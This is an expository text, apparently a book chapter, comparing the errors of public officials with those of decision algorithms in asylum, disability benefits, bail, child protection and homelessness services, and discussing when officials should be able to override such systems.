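A hardship clause helps only those who know about it and can explain their situation, and people in the greatest difficulty may do neither. Bovens and Zouridis therefore also suggested panels of clients to review how a system worked, and public access to its decision trees, so that citizens and advice groups could check how its designers had interpreted the law. The city could add its own rule that if ten people ask for relief because their employers paid February's wages in March, it should change the definition of income for everyone, including claimants who never asked.

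## Weighing officials' errors against a system's

Many decisions still need judgement after the formal rules have been applied, and both officials and software can get that judgement wrong. Bounded rationality affects both officials and software designers, so it does not settle which of them should decide, but it suggests that they will make different kinds of mistake. An official who takes the first acceptable answer may decide a case differently from a colleague, or from how she would have decided it on a quieter day. An agency choosing between officials and a program has to compare these inconsistent errors with the program's errors, which repeat in every similar case.

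### How much officials disagree

Usually only one official decides each case, so researchers rarely see two of them judge the same person. They compare how often different officials approve cases instead. Suppose one benefits officer grants 60 per cent of her claims and a colleague grants 30 per cent. The first officer may be more generous, or her claimants may have better evidence. If a clerk assigns the claims at random, both officers will get a similar mix over several hundred claims, so the gap must come mainly from the officers. If both then decided the same hundred claims at those rates, they would disagree on at least 30. Equal rates don't show that officers agree, since two officers who each grant half of the same claims might agree on every claim or on none.

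American asylum offices assign cases at random, which makes them useful for comparing officials' decisions. An applicant must show a well-founded fear of persecution, so the official must decide whether the story is true and whether the facts meet the legal test. Ramji-Nogales, Schoenholtz and Schrag (2007), in *Refugee Roulette*, examined about 133,000 decisions by asylum officers and 140,000 by immigration judges, who work for the Justice Department. Colombian applicants in Miami had a 5 per cent chance of asylum with one judge and an 88 per cent chance with another in the same building. In one regional asylum office, some officers granted asylum to no Chinese applicants and others to as many as 68 per cent, even though a supervisor had reviewed every officer's decision.

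Some of this variation is luck. Ramji-Nogales and colleagues counted an officer as an outlier if her grant rate differed from the office average by more than half of that average. In the office just described, the average for Chinese applicants was 15 per cent, so officers with rates below 7.5 or above 22.5 per cent were outliers. The comparison included officers with as few as 25 Chinese cases, and an officer with that few cases and average standards would fall outside those limits about a quarter of the time. But 31 of the 52 officers fell outside them, far more than chance alone would explain. In another region, only one officer in 64 was an outlier across the main nationalities. That region's average grant rate was 62 per cent, which makes officers less likely to count as outliers, but the result still suggests that wide disagreement is not inevitable.

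The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, later used statistical models to hold some features of the cases constant. GAO's *Asylum* (2016) estimated that a representative applicant's chances of being granted asylum, if they had applied before facing deportation proceedings, would vary by 47 percentage points between judges. GAO had no data on the merits of individual claims. The 47-point range was meant to cover 95 per cent of judges, so it reflects the gap between a very strict judge and a very lenient one. Two judges picked at random would usually be closer.

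Auerbach and Sobel (2026) argue in *Measuring Public Institutions and their Agents* that both studies exaggerate the inconsistency. Random assignment within a court does not make all its judges comparable, because some may hear more cases involving children and some may have left before others arrived. They therefore compared each judge only with colleagues who held hearings on the same day and could have received the same case. Using about 92,000 applications filed between 2007 and 2014, they estimated that two such judges would reach the same result 78 per cent of the time. Disagreement was concentrated in New York, where six of the twenty busiest judges differed from their colleagues by more than 30 percentage points on average.

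Auerbach and Sobel's figure of 78 per cent assumes that evidence missing from the court's database, such as the applicant's testimony, pushes judges towards the same answer as strongly as the recorded facts do. Without any assumption about that evidence, the data are consistent with agreement anywhere between 63 and 88 per cent. The two researchers also counted applications that applicants withdrew or courts closed for other reasons as "not granted", along with denials. This is defensible, since an applicant may withdraw because of the judge assigned to her. But six cases in ten ended with neither a grant nor a denial, so the figure does not measure agreement on the merits. Even if the 78 per cent is right, about one applicant in five would have had a different result before another available judge.

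Decision-makers can also agree often and still make many wrong decisions. *Asylum Denials Rise to 94% Amid the Remaking of the Immigration Court* (2026), by TRAC, a non-profit group that analyses court records, found that judges granted only 5.5 per cent of asylum cases in June 2026. Two judges who each granted that share by drawing lots would agree about 90 per cent of the time. TRAC also followed 130 judges who decided asylum cases throughout the fiscal years 2021 to 2026. Three-quarters of them denied a larger share in 2026 than in 2021, and their denial rates rose by an average of 33 percentage points. An applicant's chances could therefore depend on the year as well as on the judge, although policies and the mix of cases also changed, so the rise does not measure a change in the judges' own standards.

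### Disability claims and the examiner

Asylum is an extreme case, because there is often little evidence beyond the applicant's word. Disability examiners have medical records, a fixed sequence of questions and a grid that relates age, education and work experience to the result. Maestas, Mullen and Strand (2013), in *Does Disability Insurance Receipt Discourage Work?*, studied 2.2 million American claims from 2005 and 2006, decided by about 8,700 examiners. In most offices, a computer gave each new claim to the next available examiner. Exceptions included claims involving terminal illness, and some offices trained new examiners by giving them claims involving particular kinds of impairment.

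Examiners' approval rates had a standard deviation of 10 percentage points, which measures how far they typically lay from the average. The standard deviation fell to 6 points after Maestas and colleagues adjusted for claimants' age, impairment, past earnings and other features. Much of the apparent inconsistency therefore came from differences in caseloads, which a comparison of raw approval rates would have wrongly attributed to the examiners.

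The first decision still depended on the examiner for an estimated 60 per cent of claimants, and the final result, after appeals and new applications, for 23 per cent. Appeals corrected many of these differences, but a case that reached a judge took more than two years on average. The 23 per cent figure compares the strictest examiner with the most lenient. If the average examiner in each office had decided every claim, only about 2 per cent of claimants would have had a different final result. Maestas and colleagues point out that these figures do not show that any particular decision was wrong, only that another examiner in the same office would have reached a different one.

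Claimants whose results depended on the examiner were more likely to be young, to have low past earnings or to have mental impairments. Officials seem to differ most when the evidence is hardest to interpret, and a formula would probably be less reliable for these claimants too.

### What pressure of work does

Recent evidence only weakly supports Lipsky's expectation that heavy caseloads make decisions worse. *What's in a Queue?* (2026) reports an experiment in which people who were not officials worked through a visible queue of small, medium and large jobs. They spent about 16.5 seconds on a job when another had just arrived and 24.1 seconds when none had arrived for a while. Their error rate stayed between 10 and 13 per cent, with no clear trend. But they picked easier jobs out of turn 28 per cent of the time just after an arrival, compared with 11 per cent later, and people who did this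 made more errors. Pressure may therefore affect which cases officials take up more than how well they handle each one, although such short jobs are a poor proxy for deciding a disability case.

Officials speed up when they have to. Shumway and Wilson (2022), in *Workplace disruptions, judge caseloads, and judge decisions*, found that when an American disability judge retired, the remaining judges decided about 5 per cent more cases for six months. Targets can also favour the quickest kind of decision. In October 2018 the US government set quotas for immigration judges, who may order an applicant's removal without a hearing on the merits if the applicant arrives late or not at all. The economics publication ProMarket reported that about 5,000 more people received such orders in the following year. That before-and-after comparison does not account for other changes at the time, and *Executive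 Control of Agency Adjudication* left the quotas out of its analysis because there was no credible way to isolate their effect.

Officials' performance also depends on how they are managed. James (2024), in *The Effect of Managers on Public Service Provision*, used reviews of Texas benefit cases and found that managers' teams differed widely in how many applications they handled and in the quality of their decisions. An agency that finds its officials inconsistent should look at who trains and supervises them before it concludes that people cannot do the job.

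### Adding up bias and noise

To compare officials with a program, an agency needs a single measure that covers both kinds of mistake. Statisticians often use the *mean squared error*. They take the difference between each decision and the correct answer, square it, and average the squares. For any one case, the result splits into two parts:

mean squared error = bias² + noise²

Bias here is the average error, and noise is the standard deviation of the decisions around their own average. Suppose a man's true need for care is 50 on a scale of 0 to 100, and four assessors score him at 44, 50, 60 and 62. Their average is 54, so their bias is 4 and its square is 16. The scores differ from their average by 10, 4, 6 and 8, and the average of the squares of those differences, which is the noise squared, is also 54. The assessors' errors are −6, 0, 10 and 12, and the average of their squares is 70,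 the sum of the squared bias and the squared noise.

The mean squared error always equals the bias squared plus the average squared deviation, because each error is the shared bias plus an individual deviation. Squaring that sum also produces a term that multiplies the two, but it averages to zero because the deviations do. Kahneman, Sibony and Sunstein built their book *Noise* (2021) around this old result because it shows that inconsistency does harm even when officials are right on average, since giving one claimant too much care does not help another who gets too little.

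Suppose a city assesses thousands of people on this scale. Its officials have no bias, but their scores for each person have a standard deviation of 10, so their mean squared error is 100. A formula always gives the same score for the same record, so it has no noise. It is off by 2 points for nine people in ten. The rest can wash, dress and walk without help, but have early dementia and leave the gas on. The form mostly covers physical tasks, so the formula scores these people 30 points too low.

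| Mean squared error | Officials | Formula | Formula, with the tenth group sent to officials |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nine people in ten | 100 | 4 | 4 |
| The tenth | 100 | 900 | 100 |
| Everyone | 100 | 93.6 | 13.6 |

The formula has the lower average squared error, at 93.6 (nine-tenths of 4 plus one-tenth of 900). But for people with early dementia, its squared error is nine times the officials'. Its overall advantage would also disappear if that group grew from 10 to 11 per cent of claimants, because its average would rise to about 102.6, above the officials'.

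The choice of measure also affects the answer. Squaring gives large errors extra weight. If the city instead averaged the absolute size of the errors, the formula would score 4.8 and officials about 8, assuming officials' errors are normally distributed. Neither measure distinguishes giving too much care from giving too little, although a missed dementia case may end in a fire. The two kinds of mistake differ even more in asylum cases. Ramji-Nogales and colleagues note that false claims that succeed weaken public support for refugees, but a wrongful refusal can send someone back to torture. The agency should decide, as a matter of policy, how much worse one mistake is than the other before it sees whether officials or the system score better.

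Dividing the cases gives by far the best result in the table, but the city can do this only if it can recognise the tenth group in advance. A question on the form about memory might find most of them. If it found only half, the average would be 53.6. The city could also reduce noise without any formula by having two officials score everyone independently and averaging their scores. This would cut the mean squared error from 100 to 50, at roughly twice the cost. Training may also help. The Social Security Administration's *Trends in Social Security Disability Insurance* suggests that more training for judges, together with better case assignment and monitoring, may have reduced the number whose approval rates were far from the average.

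### Designers have limits too

The formula missed people with dementia because nobody who designed the form had thought to ask about memory. Simon's 1973 paper on ill-structured problems helps explain why such omissions are hard to avoid. His main example was an architect designing a house. The client's first wishes do not define the problem, and the architect cannot list every requirement at the start. Sketching a room reminds the architect that it needs light, adding a window leads to thinking about heating, and a drawing may remind the client of something she forgot to mention. The architect works on one small, fairly clear problem at a time, and the whole problem takes shape only as the work goes on.

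An assessor who visits a claimant to discuss a bath rail may notice spoiled food in the fridge, ask about meals and then medicines, and find that bathing is the least serious of the claimant's difficulties. A formula with fixed inputs will take account of the food only if its designers thought to ask about it.

Simon saw no sharp boundary between well-structured and ill-structured problems, and he argued that a program could handle ill-structured ones if it could retrieve new considerations as it worked. His argument counts against a fixed list of questions more than against computers. It also gives limited support to those who defend officials, because an assessor with ten minutes and a standard form may not look in the fridge either.

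A system is also limited to recorded data, however much computing power it has. The official may hear hesitation in a voice or see bruises that no field describes. Some of this information helps her and some of it misleads her, as when a confident manner passes for honesty. Training a model on past decisions does not remove the limit. If thousands of officials scored earlier claimants, the model will tend to reproduce their average for people with similar records. That removes most of the noise, but if officials as a group underrated mental illness, the model's scores will too. A model trained on asylum decisions from 2021 would have learned a pattern that judges had largely abandoned by 2026.

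The German psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer has spent decades studying when simple rules predict better than complicated ones. One such rule, *take-the-best*, compares two options on the most reliable clue and moves to the next clue only if the first does not separate them. In *How Good Are Simple Heuristics?* (1999), Czerlinski, Gigerenzer and Goldstein tested it on 20 problems, such as predicting which of two schools had the higher dropout rate. Multiple regression, a standard method that weighs all the clues together, was right 77 per cent of the time on the data used to set its weights, against 75 per cent for take-the-best. On new data, regression fell to 68 per cent and take-the-best to 71.

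Gigerenzer and Brighton explained this in *Homo Heuristicus* (2009) with a formula related to the one for bias and noise. A method with many adjustable weights can fit real patterns closely, which lowers its bias. But with few past cases it also fits accidents, so a different sample would have produced different weights and answers. Statisticians call this sensitivity *variance*. A simple rule ignores some real patterns but changes less from sample to sample. It tends to do better when past cases are few, possible clues are many and conditions keep changing. A complicated model has a better chance when it can learn from millions of tax returns under a stable law.

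Gigerenzer's work gives officials only a qualified defence. A caseworker who relies on one or two good reasons may predict as well as an elaborate model, and leaving information out is not always laziness. But once somebody has identified those reasons, an agency can write them into a short program that applies them every time. His work mainly supports testing a simple rule, on cases that nobody used to design it, before buying a complex system. His tests also require a correct answer to predict, such as a school's dropout rate, and there may be no later event that shows whether a home was "suitable".

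### What an agency has to measure

An agency can measure its officials' noise directly by taking a random sample of real files and having several officials decide each one without seeing the others' answers or the system's. To measure bias, it also needs a reference answer, perhaps from a panel with more time and the power to visit claimants or ask for more evidence. Auerbach and Sobel warn that model cases may not resemble the ones officials usually meet, and that people may behave differently when they know they are being tested. Mixing unmarked copies of real files into ordinary work would reduce both problems.

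The system must decide the same files using only the data available on the day, because corrections that arrived later would make it look more accurate than it could have been. The agency should report errors separately for groups whose lives the records describe poorly, since an overall figure of 93.6 would hide the errors in the cases of people with dementia. For ordinary cases, the agency also needs to log who decided each one and how it was assigned to that person. Without the log, nobody can later tell whether an official was strict or had a difficult caseload.

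Appeals cannot fully substitute for a reference answer because claimants choose whether to appeal. In the study by Maestas and colleagues, about three-quarters of the refused claimants who took their cases further eventually succeeded. About 35 per cent of those refused did not appeal to a judge, and no one can tell from their files how many would have won.

When an agency compares officials' decisions with a system's, the hardest data to get are on what would have happened if officials had decided differently. Suppose officials decide 1,000 claims for a benefit meant for people who cannot work, and a system would have decided 200 of them differently, refusing 100 people whom officials accepted and accepting 100 whom they refused. The agency follows up the 100 people whom only officials accepted and concludes that 40 could have worked, so the system was right about 40 and the officials about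 60. It has no comparable evidence on the 100 whom only the system would have accepted, because nobody knows how they would have fared with the benefit, and some have stopped answering letters. The system could therefore have been right in anywhere from 40 of the 200 disputed cases, if none of those people qualified, to 140, if all of them did.

Past decisions determine which outcomes are recorded, a problem researchers call *selective labels*. One shortcut is to assume that refused people would have turned out like accepted people with the same recorded features. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) points out that the official may have known something that isn't in the database. If she refused the claimants who looked healthiest in person, the shortcut will make them seem more deserving than they were, and a system that would have accepted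 them will look better than it is.

Assigning cases to officials at random gives an agency some evidence of how refused applicants would have fared if approved. By chance, some people whom a strict official would have refused go to a lenient one, and the agency can see what happens to them. *Leniency Designs* (2025), a guide to this method, states that being assigned to a particular official must affect the outcome only through the decision itself. This condition is easy to break. If lenient officials also give better advice, for example, the agency will mistake the effects of the advice for effects of the benefit.

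Maestas and colleagues used the method to study disability claimants whose results depended on which examiner they had. Without the benefit, the share of these claimants in work two years later would have been 28 percentage points higher, and the share earning above the legal limit for "substantial" work would have been 19 points higher. Most of them would therefore not have earned that much even if refused. This finding is better evidence of the quality of the agency's decisions than the examiners' disagreement is, but it is still an imperfect guide to disability, because a person able to work may not find a job.

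An agency can also randomise the use of the system. *Better Together?* (2025) describes a trial in child protection that gave workers access to an algorithm's score for some children and withheld it for others. Even a large trial can lose much of its sample. This one began with 15,023 records of children in referrals, but 5,998 remained after the researchers removed repeat referrals, children without scores and households already in the trial. Problems with the randomisation forced further cuts.

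None of these methods covers people whom every official would refuse, who made up about 20 per cent of applicants in the disability study. To learn whether those refusals were right, an agency would have to accept a few such people at random, but the law may not allow it to pay a benefit to someone it believes does not qualify. In asylum cases, the evidence that a refusal was wrong usually leaves the country with the applicant. One African man lost at every stage of the American system, and his attackers nearly killed him after his forced return. He wrote a book with one of the scholars behind *Refugee Roulette*, but his case would appear in the immigration court's records as an ordinary denial.

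## When letting officials overrule the system helps

A system can make fewer mistakes than officials overall and still make some that an official would notice. Letting officials override the system can correct those mistakes, but it can also replace correct results with wrong ones. It therefore helps only if officials are right often enough when they override the system.

### The override test

Suppose a claim can only be granted or refused, and only one of these outcomes is correct. An override removes an error if the system was wrong and adds one if it was right. When both kinds of error are equally serious, overrides help only if more than half of them are right. If officials make *N* overrides and a share *p* of them are right, the number of errors changes by *N*(1 − 2*p*).

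Suppose a system decides 10,000 claims and gets 500 wrong. The agency first lets officials override it for any reason, then only on stated grounds, such as that a record belongs to someone else or that the claimant has produced a document the system lacked.

| | No overrides | Any reason | Stated grounds only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overrides | 0 | 600 | 200 |
| Right (errors removed) | 0 | 240 | 150 |
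| Wrong (errors added) | 0 | 360 | 50 |
| Errors at the end | 500 | 620 | 400 |

The officials who override for any reason are quite good at finding mistakes. They are right 40 per cent of the time, compared with 5 per cent if they picked claims at random. They still do harm, because the system makes so few errors that most of their overrides reverse correct decisions. The test gets harder to pass as systems improve. If this system made only 100 errors, officials who found all of them would still make matters worse if they overrode more than 200 claims.

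Limiting the grounds also prevents some correct overrides. If the 200 permitted overrides were among the original 600, officials have given up 400 others, 90 of which were right. A complete ban, like the one Australia imposed on its aged care assessors, would leave all 500 errors in place.

Wrong refusals and wrong grants seldom do equal harm. Suppose the agency decides that a wrong refusal is four times as harmful as a wrong grant. Overriding a refusal then prevents four units of harm if the official is right and adds one if she is wrong. One right override offsets four wrong ones, so overriding refusals reduces total harm if more than one in five overrides is right. Overriding a grant prevents one unit if she is right and adds four if she is wrong, so overriding grants reduces total harm only if more than four in five overrides are right.

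Suppose 400 of the 600 overrides turned refusals into grants, the other 200 turned grants into refusals, and officials were right 40 per cent of the time in both groups. In the first group, 160 correct overrides save 640 units and 240 wrong ones add 240, a net gain of 400. In the second group, 80 correct overrides save 80 units and 120 wrong ones add 480, a net loss of 400. The gain and loss would cancel out, but the agency could keep the whole gain by letting officials overturn only refusals.

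The test takes fairly little work because an agency needs reference answers only for the claims that officials overrode, or a random sample of them, and not for all 10,000. But it works only for decisions that have a right answer. Debt waivers don't, so for those the agency can only check whether an override fits its policy. The test also leaves out errors that officials never question because of automation bias.

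### Bail judges who did worse than a lottery

In *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (2023; published in the *Review of Economic Studies* in 2025), Angelova, Dobbie and Yang measured how bail judges in a large city in the eastern United States override an algorithm's recommendations. The judges decide whether a defendant goes home or stays in jail before trial. The law there lets them consider only the risks that the defendant will fail to appear in court or be arrested again. The algorithm scores these risks from criminal history, age and similar facts, and recommends detention for about the riskiest 16 per cent of defendants.

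Judges could override the algorithm for any reason. Between October 2016 and March 2020, 62 judges decided 37,855 cases and overrode it in 18 per cent of them. They rejected 12 per cent of its recommendations to release and 54 per cent of its recommendations to detain.

A lenient judge may see more misconduct than a strict one without being any worse at judging risk. Angelova and colleagues therefore compared each judge with the algorithm at the same release rate. If a judge released 80 defendants in 100, they compared the misconduct of those 80 with that of the 80 the algorithm scored as safest. Some of the algorithm's 80 had been jailed, so the researchers couldn't observe how they would have behaved if released, a problem known as selective labels. But the court assigned judges almost at random, and some judges released nearly everyone below a given score, so the researchers could use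 those judges' records to estimate the missing outcomes.

The study found that 90 per cent of the judges did worse than the algorithm. On average, the judges' decisions raised misconduct by 2.4 percentage points. An estimated 69 per cent of judges (with a standard error of 14 points) would have done better by releasing the same number of defendants by lottery. Of the defendants whom judges released, 15.9 per cent committed misconduct, compared with an estimated 14.7 per cent of all defendants if everyone had been released. If that estimate is right, the jailed defendants were on average less likely to commit misconduct than the released ones. The gap is small and could be partly chance, but there is no sign that the judges were jailing the riskier defendants.

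The remaining 10 per cent of judges beat the algorithm, and they also tended to treat white and non-white defendants of equal risk more alike. They overrode it about as often as their colleagues did. Years on the bench, sex, race, political party and a law degree did not predict which judges were better. The only characteristic that did was a past career in the police, which made a judge less likely to be in this group. Performance was not just luck, since judges who did well in the first half of their cases tended to do well in the second, with a correlation of 0.64 after adjusting for statistical noise.

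The better judges seem to have used information that the algorithm lacked and picked out the useful parts. In a survey, they gave more weight to defendants' mental health, drug use and money, while the weaker judges gave more to demographic factors such as race. The weaker judges also gave too much weight to an out-of-state address. After hearing a case in which somebody had been arrested for serious violence while on release, they jailed more low-risk defendants in unrelated cases. Angelova and colleagues call this part of their evidence suggestive, and their estimates for individual judges are too noisy to sort all 62 reliably.

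Other research has also found problems with overrides. Angelova and colleagues cite Hoffman, Kahn and Li (2018), who found that managers who often overrode a hiring recommendation ended up with worse staff. The Intercept (2020) reported on a 2019 study by Alex Albright, which found that Kentucky judges overrode moderate risk scores to demand cash bail more often when the defendant was Black. According to the same article, however, Kentucky's tool rated people with no permanent address as likely to miss court, but staff at the Bail Project, a charity, were helping their homeless clients get there. A judge who knew about this help had good reason to override the score.

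### Call screeners who caught faulty scores

The evidence from child protection is more favourable to officials. In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, screeners take reports that a child may be at risk and decide which to investigate. Abuse allegations must go to an investigator by law, so the screeners mostly make decisions about neglect. In August 2016 the county gave them the Allegheny Family Screening Tool, a model that scores each report from 1 to 20 using public records about the family. Reports with the highest scores are investigated by default, and a screener needs a supervisor's approval to close the case instead.

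For a time, faulty database queries gave the model zeros in place of some facts, so screeners saw wrong scores. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) examined whether screeners noticed. For reports made between August 2016 and December 2017, it compared the score shown with the score that correct data would have produced.

When the screen showed a score between 11 and 15, screeners referred for investigation almost 60 per cent of the cases whose score was too low and about 30 per cent of the others. Investigators, who did not see the scores, mostly confirmed the screeners' suspicions. They opened a case for more than half of the families they visited whose score was too low, against 15 per cent of the other families they visited. Screeners were worse at spotting scores that were too high. They referred 66 per cent of all cases that the screen marked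 for mandatory investigation, and 57 per cent of those marked by mistake.

De-Arteaga and colleagues suggest that the screeners did so well because they could look up the underlying records, which still held the correct facts, and had learned to read those records before the tool existed. Staff who have only worked with a score might not check. The tool's lack of an explanation may also have helped, because a tidy summary of the wrong facts could have discouraged screeners from opening the file.

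This is good evidence that officials can catch faulty data. It does not show that their overrides passed the test, because De-Arteaga and colleagues mainly measured agreement with the corrected score, which can also be wrong about a child.

*How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions* (Cheng, Stapleton and colleagues, 2022) examined the same county and found that screeners' decisions differed less between Black and white children than decisions based on the tool's scores alone would have. A summary published under the same title by the research group GroupLens (2022) gives an example of how this could happen. One worker checked a family's criminal records only for signs that the parents abused drugs, because the worker thought a prison term from ten years earlier was irrelevant to the present. If Black parents are more likely to have old convictions, ignoring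 those convictions narrows the gap, whether or not the worker intended it.

A larger study has appeared since those two. In *Algorithms, Humans, and Racial Disparities in Child Protection Systems*, Rittenhouse, Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan (2026) object that Cheng and colleagues compared the screeners with the tool deciding alone, a purely theoretical arrangement that the county never intended. Rittenhouse and colleagues instead compared decisions on nearly 80,000 reports from before and after the tool was introduced in August 2016. Before the tool, screeners investigated reports about Black children 10.9 percentage points more often than reports about white children. Introducing it cut that gap by 3.3 points. De-Arteaga and colleagues had found no significant change, but their data ended in 2017.

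The two results are compatible. Cheng and colleagues compared screeners who had the tool with the tool alone, and Rittenhouse and colleagues compared screeners who had the tool with screeners who did not. If both are right, screeners with the tool produced a smaller racial gap than the screeners or the tool would have produced alone.

Most of the improvement came from the highest-scoring cases, where closing the file requires a supervisor's approval. The gap there fell by 6 points, or about 65 per cent. The tool changed less among lower-scoring cases, where screeners had more freedom, and the overall gap widened again in later years. Rittenhouse and colleagues infer that the default was responsible for much of the improvement. This is evidence, at least in Allegheny, for letting officials overrule the system but requiring approval when they do.

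A smaller racial gap does not prove that decisions became more accurate, so the article also examines mistakes. Cases that screeners closed, but in which a child went into foster care within six months, became 22 per cent rarer for white children and 11 per cent rarer for Black children. But among cases with the highest scores, more investigations ended without a child going into care. Those investigations were not wasted if the visits helped the families in other ways. The article discloses that Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan built the tool and still work with the county, so an independent replication would be useful.

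### How far this carries over to benefits

A benefits agency should not borrow the 90 per cent figure. The bail judges usually decided from a written report before the hearing, which lasted under five minutes, and they rarely asked the defendant anything. A caseworker who interviews a claimant, or rings her employer, learns much more that is missing from the system's data. But if she only rereads the data the system has already used, she is in much the same position as the judges, and her overrides will probably be no better.

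Whether overrides help also depends on the kind of question. De-Arteaga and colleagues distinguish diagnosis, where there is a fact that people could in principle find out, from prognosis, where everyone is guessing about the future. Bail decisions are prognosis. Most benefit conditions concern the present or the past, such as whether a claimant lived in the city in March, and an official who has the tenancy agreement can know that the system is wrong. Her overrides on such points should be right far more often than a bail judge's. But an adviser who overrides an estimate of how long someone will be unemployed is making a prognosis, as the bail judges were.

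"Good cause" for missing an appointment fits neither description well, because an official who knows all the facts must still decide what the term means. Angelova and colleagues could score judges because the law gave the judges a single, measurable aim. They warn that their method is hard to use where officials may lawfully pursue several aims, as in sentencing. For good cause, the closest substitute for a measured outcome is the judgment of an appeal body or an expert panel.

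When the Allegheny screeners wrongly sent a case forward, there was also a later check, because an investigator visited the home and could close the case. If a benefits officer wrongly overrides a refusal, the agency pays, and perhaps nobody looks at the claim again. The screeners were also sharing out a fixed number of investigations, about 45 per cent of reports both before and after the tool, so choosing one family meant passing over another. Entitlements have no such quota. But in all these places, overrides helped when the official had relevant information missing from the system or could see that the system's information was wrong, and that condition applies to benefits decisions too.

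### Rationing overrides

If officials override the system too often, an agency might limit each official to a fixed number of overrides. Pokharel, Das and Fowler (2026), in *Budgeting Discretion*, worked out how an ideal official would use them. Their example is homelessness services, where a caseworker can place a household in an emergency shelter or in transitional housing, which offers more stability but has few places.

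In their model, two households arrive in each period and there is one place to give. The default gives it to the household in greater need. Sometimes the other household would benefit more, and the caseworker can then override the default and gain the difference. She has *K* overrides to last *T* periods. Each time, she sees exactly how much an override would gain and decides whether to spend one or keep it. Write *V*(*t*, *k*) for the most total benefit she can expect with *t* periods and *k* overrides left. With *t* periods to go, including the present one, she should override if the gain is at least

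*V*(*t* − 1, *k*) − *V*(*t* − 1, *k* − 1),

which is the value of having one more override in the periods that remain.

Suppose a caseworker can override the system once in two periods. In each period, there is a one-in-two chance that an override gains nothing, a one-in-four chance that it gains 2 and a one-in-four chance that it gains 10. An override saved for the last period gains 3 on average (a quarter of 2 plus a quarter of 10), so in the first period she should use it for a gain of 10 but not for a gain of 2. Multiplying all the gains by a hundred doesn't change her choices, because the average gain from waiting rises by the same factor. Pokharel and colleagues prove in general that how often an ideal official overrides depends on the shape of the distribution of gains and not on their size.

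Now suppose instead that an override gains either nothing or 6, with equal chances. Waiting is still worth 3, but the caseworker should now take the first gain that comes, since no later gain can be larger. She uses her override in the first period half the time, up from a quarter before. An official should therefore hold some overrides back if they occasionally prevent a disaster, but use them promptly if their gains are similar in size.

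The model assumes that gains are independent from one period to the next and that the limit is strict. It also assumes that the caseworker always knows what an override will achieve and so never makes a wrong one, which matters more for an agency worried about errors. The model therefore covers how to ration good overrides. It does not address whether officials' overrides are good, which was the problem with the bail judges.

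Pokharel and colleagues compared the model with records of placements in St. Louis from 2008 to 2014, when the city had no algorithm or formula for placements and no limit on overrides. The researchers trained a short decision tree on 34 facts about each household to recover the caseworkers' usual practice. They counted the placements that differed from the tree's predictions, about 21 per cent, as overrides. Some of these may be errors in the tree's predictions, but the researchers cannot tell how many.

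When caseworkers departed from routine, they tended to send households wherever there was space. When about four more people than usual had left transitional housing in the previous week, the odds that a household predicted to go there would end up in a shelter were 19 per cent lower. Overrides were also more common on Mondays than on other weekdays, and in October, when the federal budget year starts, than in December. Using overrides early would make sense for an official who expects similar gains from them all year. But Monday's cases may be harder after a weekend with few staff, and the data are not enough to separate the two explanations. Pokharel and colleagues also found no evidence that the link between overrides and spare capacity grew stronger as the year went on.

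Households that caseworkers moved up to transitional housing had higher estimated benefits from the move than randomly chosen households with the same prediction, although they were less vulnerable. The caseworkers seem to have had some skill at picking who would benefit. That is a reason to let them depart from a needs-based default, but because St. Louis did not limit such departures, the data cannot show whether a limit would have made their choices better or worse.

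### Which power to give

Letting officials override the system for any reason, without explanation, catches the largest number of unforeseen cases, because no one has to list the acceptable reasons in advance. But it also brings back the inconsistency that the agency probably bought the system to remove. The bail study suggests that most officials will not make up for this with greater accuracy unless they have useful information that the system lacks.

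Requiring officials to give reasons for an override deters careless overrides and gives a reviewer something to check, but it also deters good ones. McLaughlin and Spiess (2022) model a recommendation as a default that is hard to depart from, as when a judge hesitates to release somebody whom the algorithm has labelled high-risk. Albright, in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, found evidence of this effect in a natural experiment where bail judges received recommendations in some cases but not in others. A recommendation of leniency made lenient decisions 30 to 40 per cent more common in marginal cases. Having to fill in a form makes departing from a recommendation harder still. An official with forty claims waiting may let a doubtful refusal stand because overriding it would take ten minutes instead of one click.

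An agency can make one kind of decision harder to overturn than another. If wrong refusals do more harm than wrong grants, it can let officials overturn a refusal with a one-line reason but require a full explanation, or a supervisor's approval, before they overturn a grant. An agency that lists permitted grounds should check whether the list favors overrides in one direction. In the bail city, the officers who prepared the reports could recommend an override in specified situations with a supervisor's approval, and nearly all the overrides they recommended were to detain. Staff may also learn which grounds are accepted, as Boston's housing staff did with emergencies.

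A cap on overrides makes officials save them for the strongest cases, if they can recognise them. But if a city allows 50 overrides a month and 60 claimants are refused because of wrong data, the last ten lose money they are entitled to, and a court would be unlikely to accept the cap as an excuse. A cap therefore makes sense only for scarce things that nobody has a right to, such as a place in transitional housing. For entitlements, the agency can instead review the work of any official, or any part of the system, that produces more overrides than expected.

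Referral to a specialist limits the power to override to a few officials. This would suit an agency whose officials vary as much as the bail judges did, but the agency has to identify the right few. It cannot do this from personnel files, so it needs a long record of how each official's past overrides turned out. An official who is right exactly half the time has about a one-in-eight chance of being right in at least 13 of her first 20 overrides, which would make her look like an expert. Over 200 overrides, she would almost never be right at least 65 per cent of the time.

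Referral is also slow, and the specialist may see only the file, so anything the front-line official noticed, such as a claimant's confusion about dates, is lost unless she writes it down. Software can make some referrals itself. De-Arteaga and colleagues describe research on models that decide a case or pass it to a person, depending on which is more likely to be right. One such medical system was more accurate than doctors or the machine alone. But such a model can refer a case only if its data give some sign that its decision may be wrong. In Allegheny, the faulty scores looked like any others on the screen, and only a screener with the family's records could see that something was missing.

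## Aged care in Australia: assessors who could not change the result

Australia has tried an almost complete ban on overrides in Support at Home, its home care programme for older people. Since 1 November 2025, an assessor has interviewed each applicant and entered the answers into the Integrated Assessment Tool, software that calculates the person's level of funding. An assessor who thinks the level is plainly too low cannot raise it, and neither can the official who formally makes the decision. Six months before the change, the government's guide had told assessors they could adjust the tool's results.

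### From an interview to a budget

The assessor usually talks to the older person at home and asks about their physical, social and personal circumstances. The assessor can also use any of 11 clinically validated measures built into the tool. The version the government trialled in 2023 included scales for incontinence and depression, a mobility index and tests of memory and thinking.

The Department of Health, Disability and Ageing (2026) described the algorithm's three layers in documents it released under freedom of information law. The first covers what the person can do. The second covers how well their existing help meets their needs, so two women who cannot wash alone may get different results if one has a daughter who helps every morning. The third consists of "compounding factors", which make a person's situation more complex than that of others with similar abilities and support.

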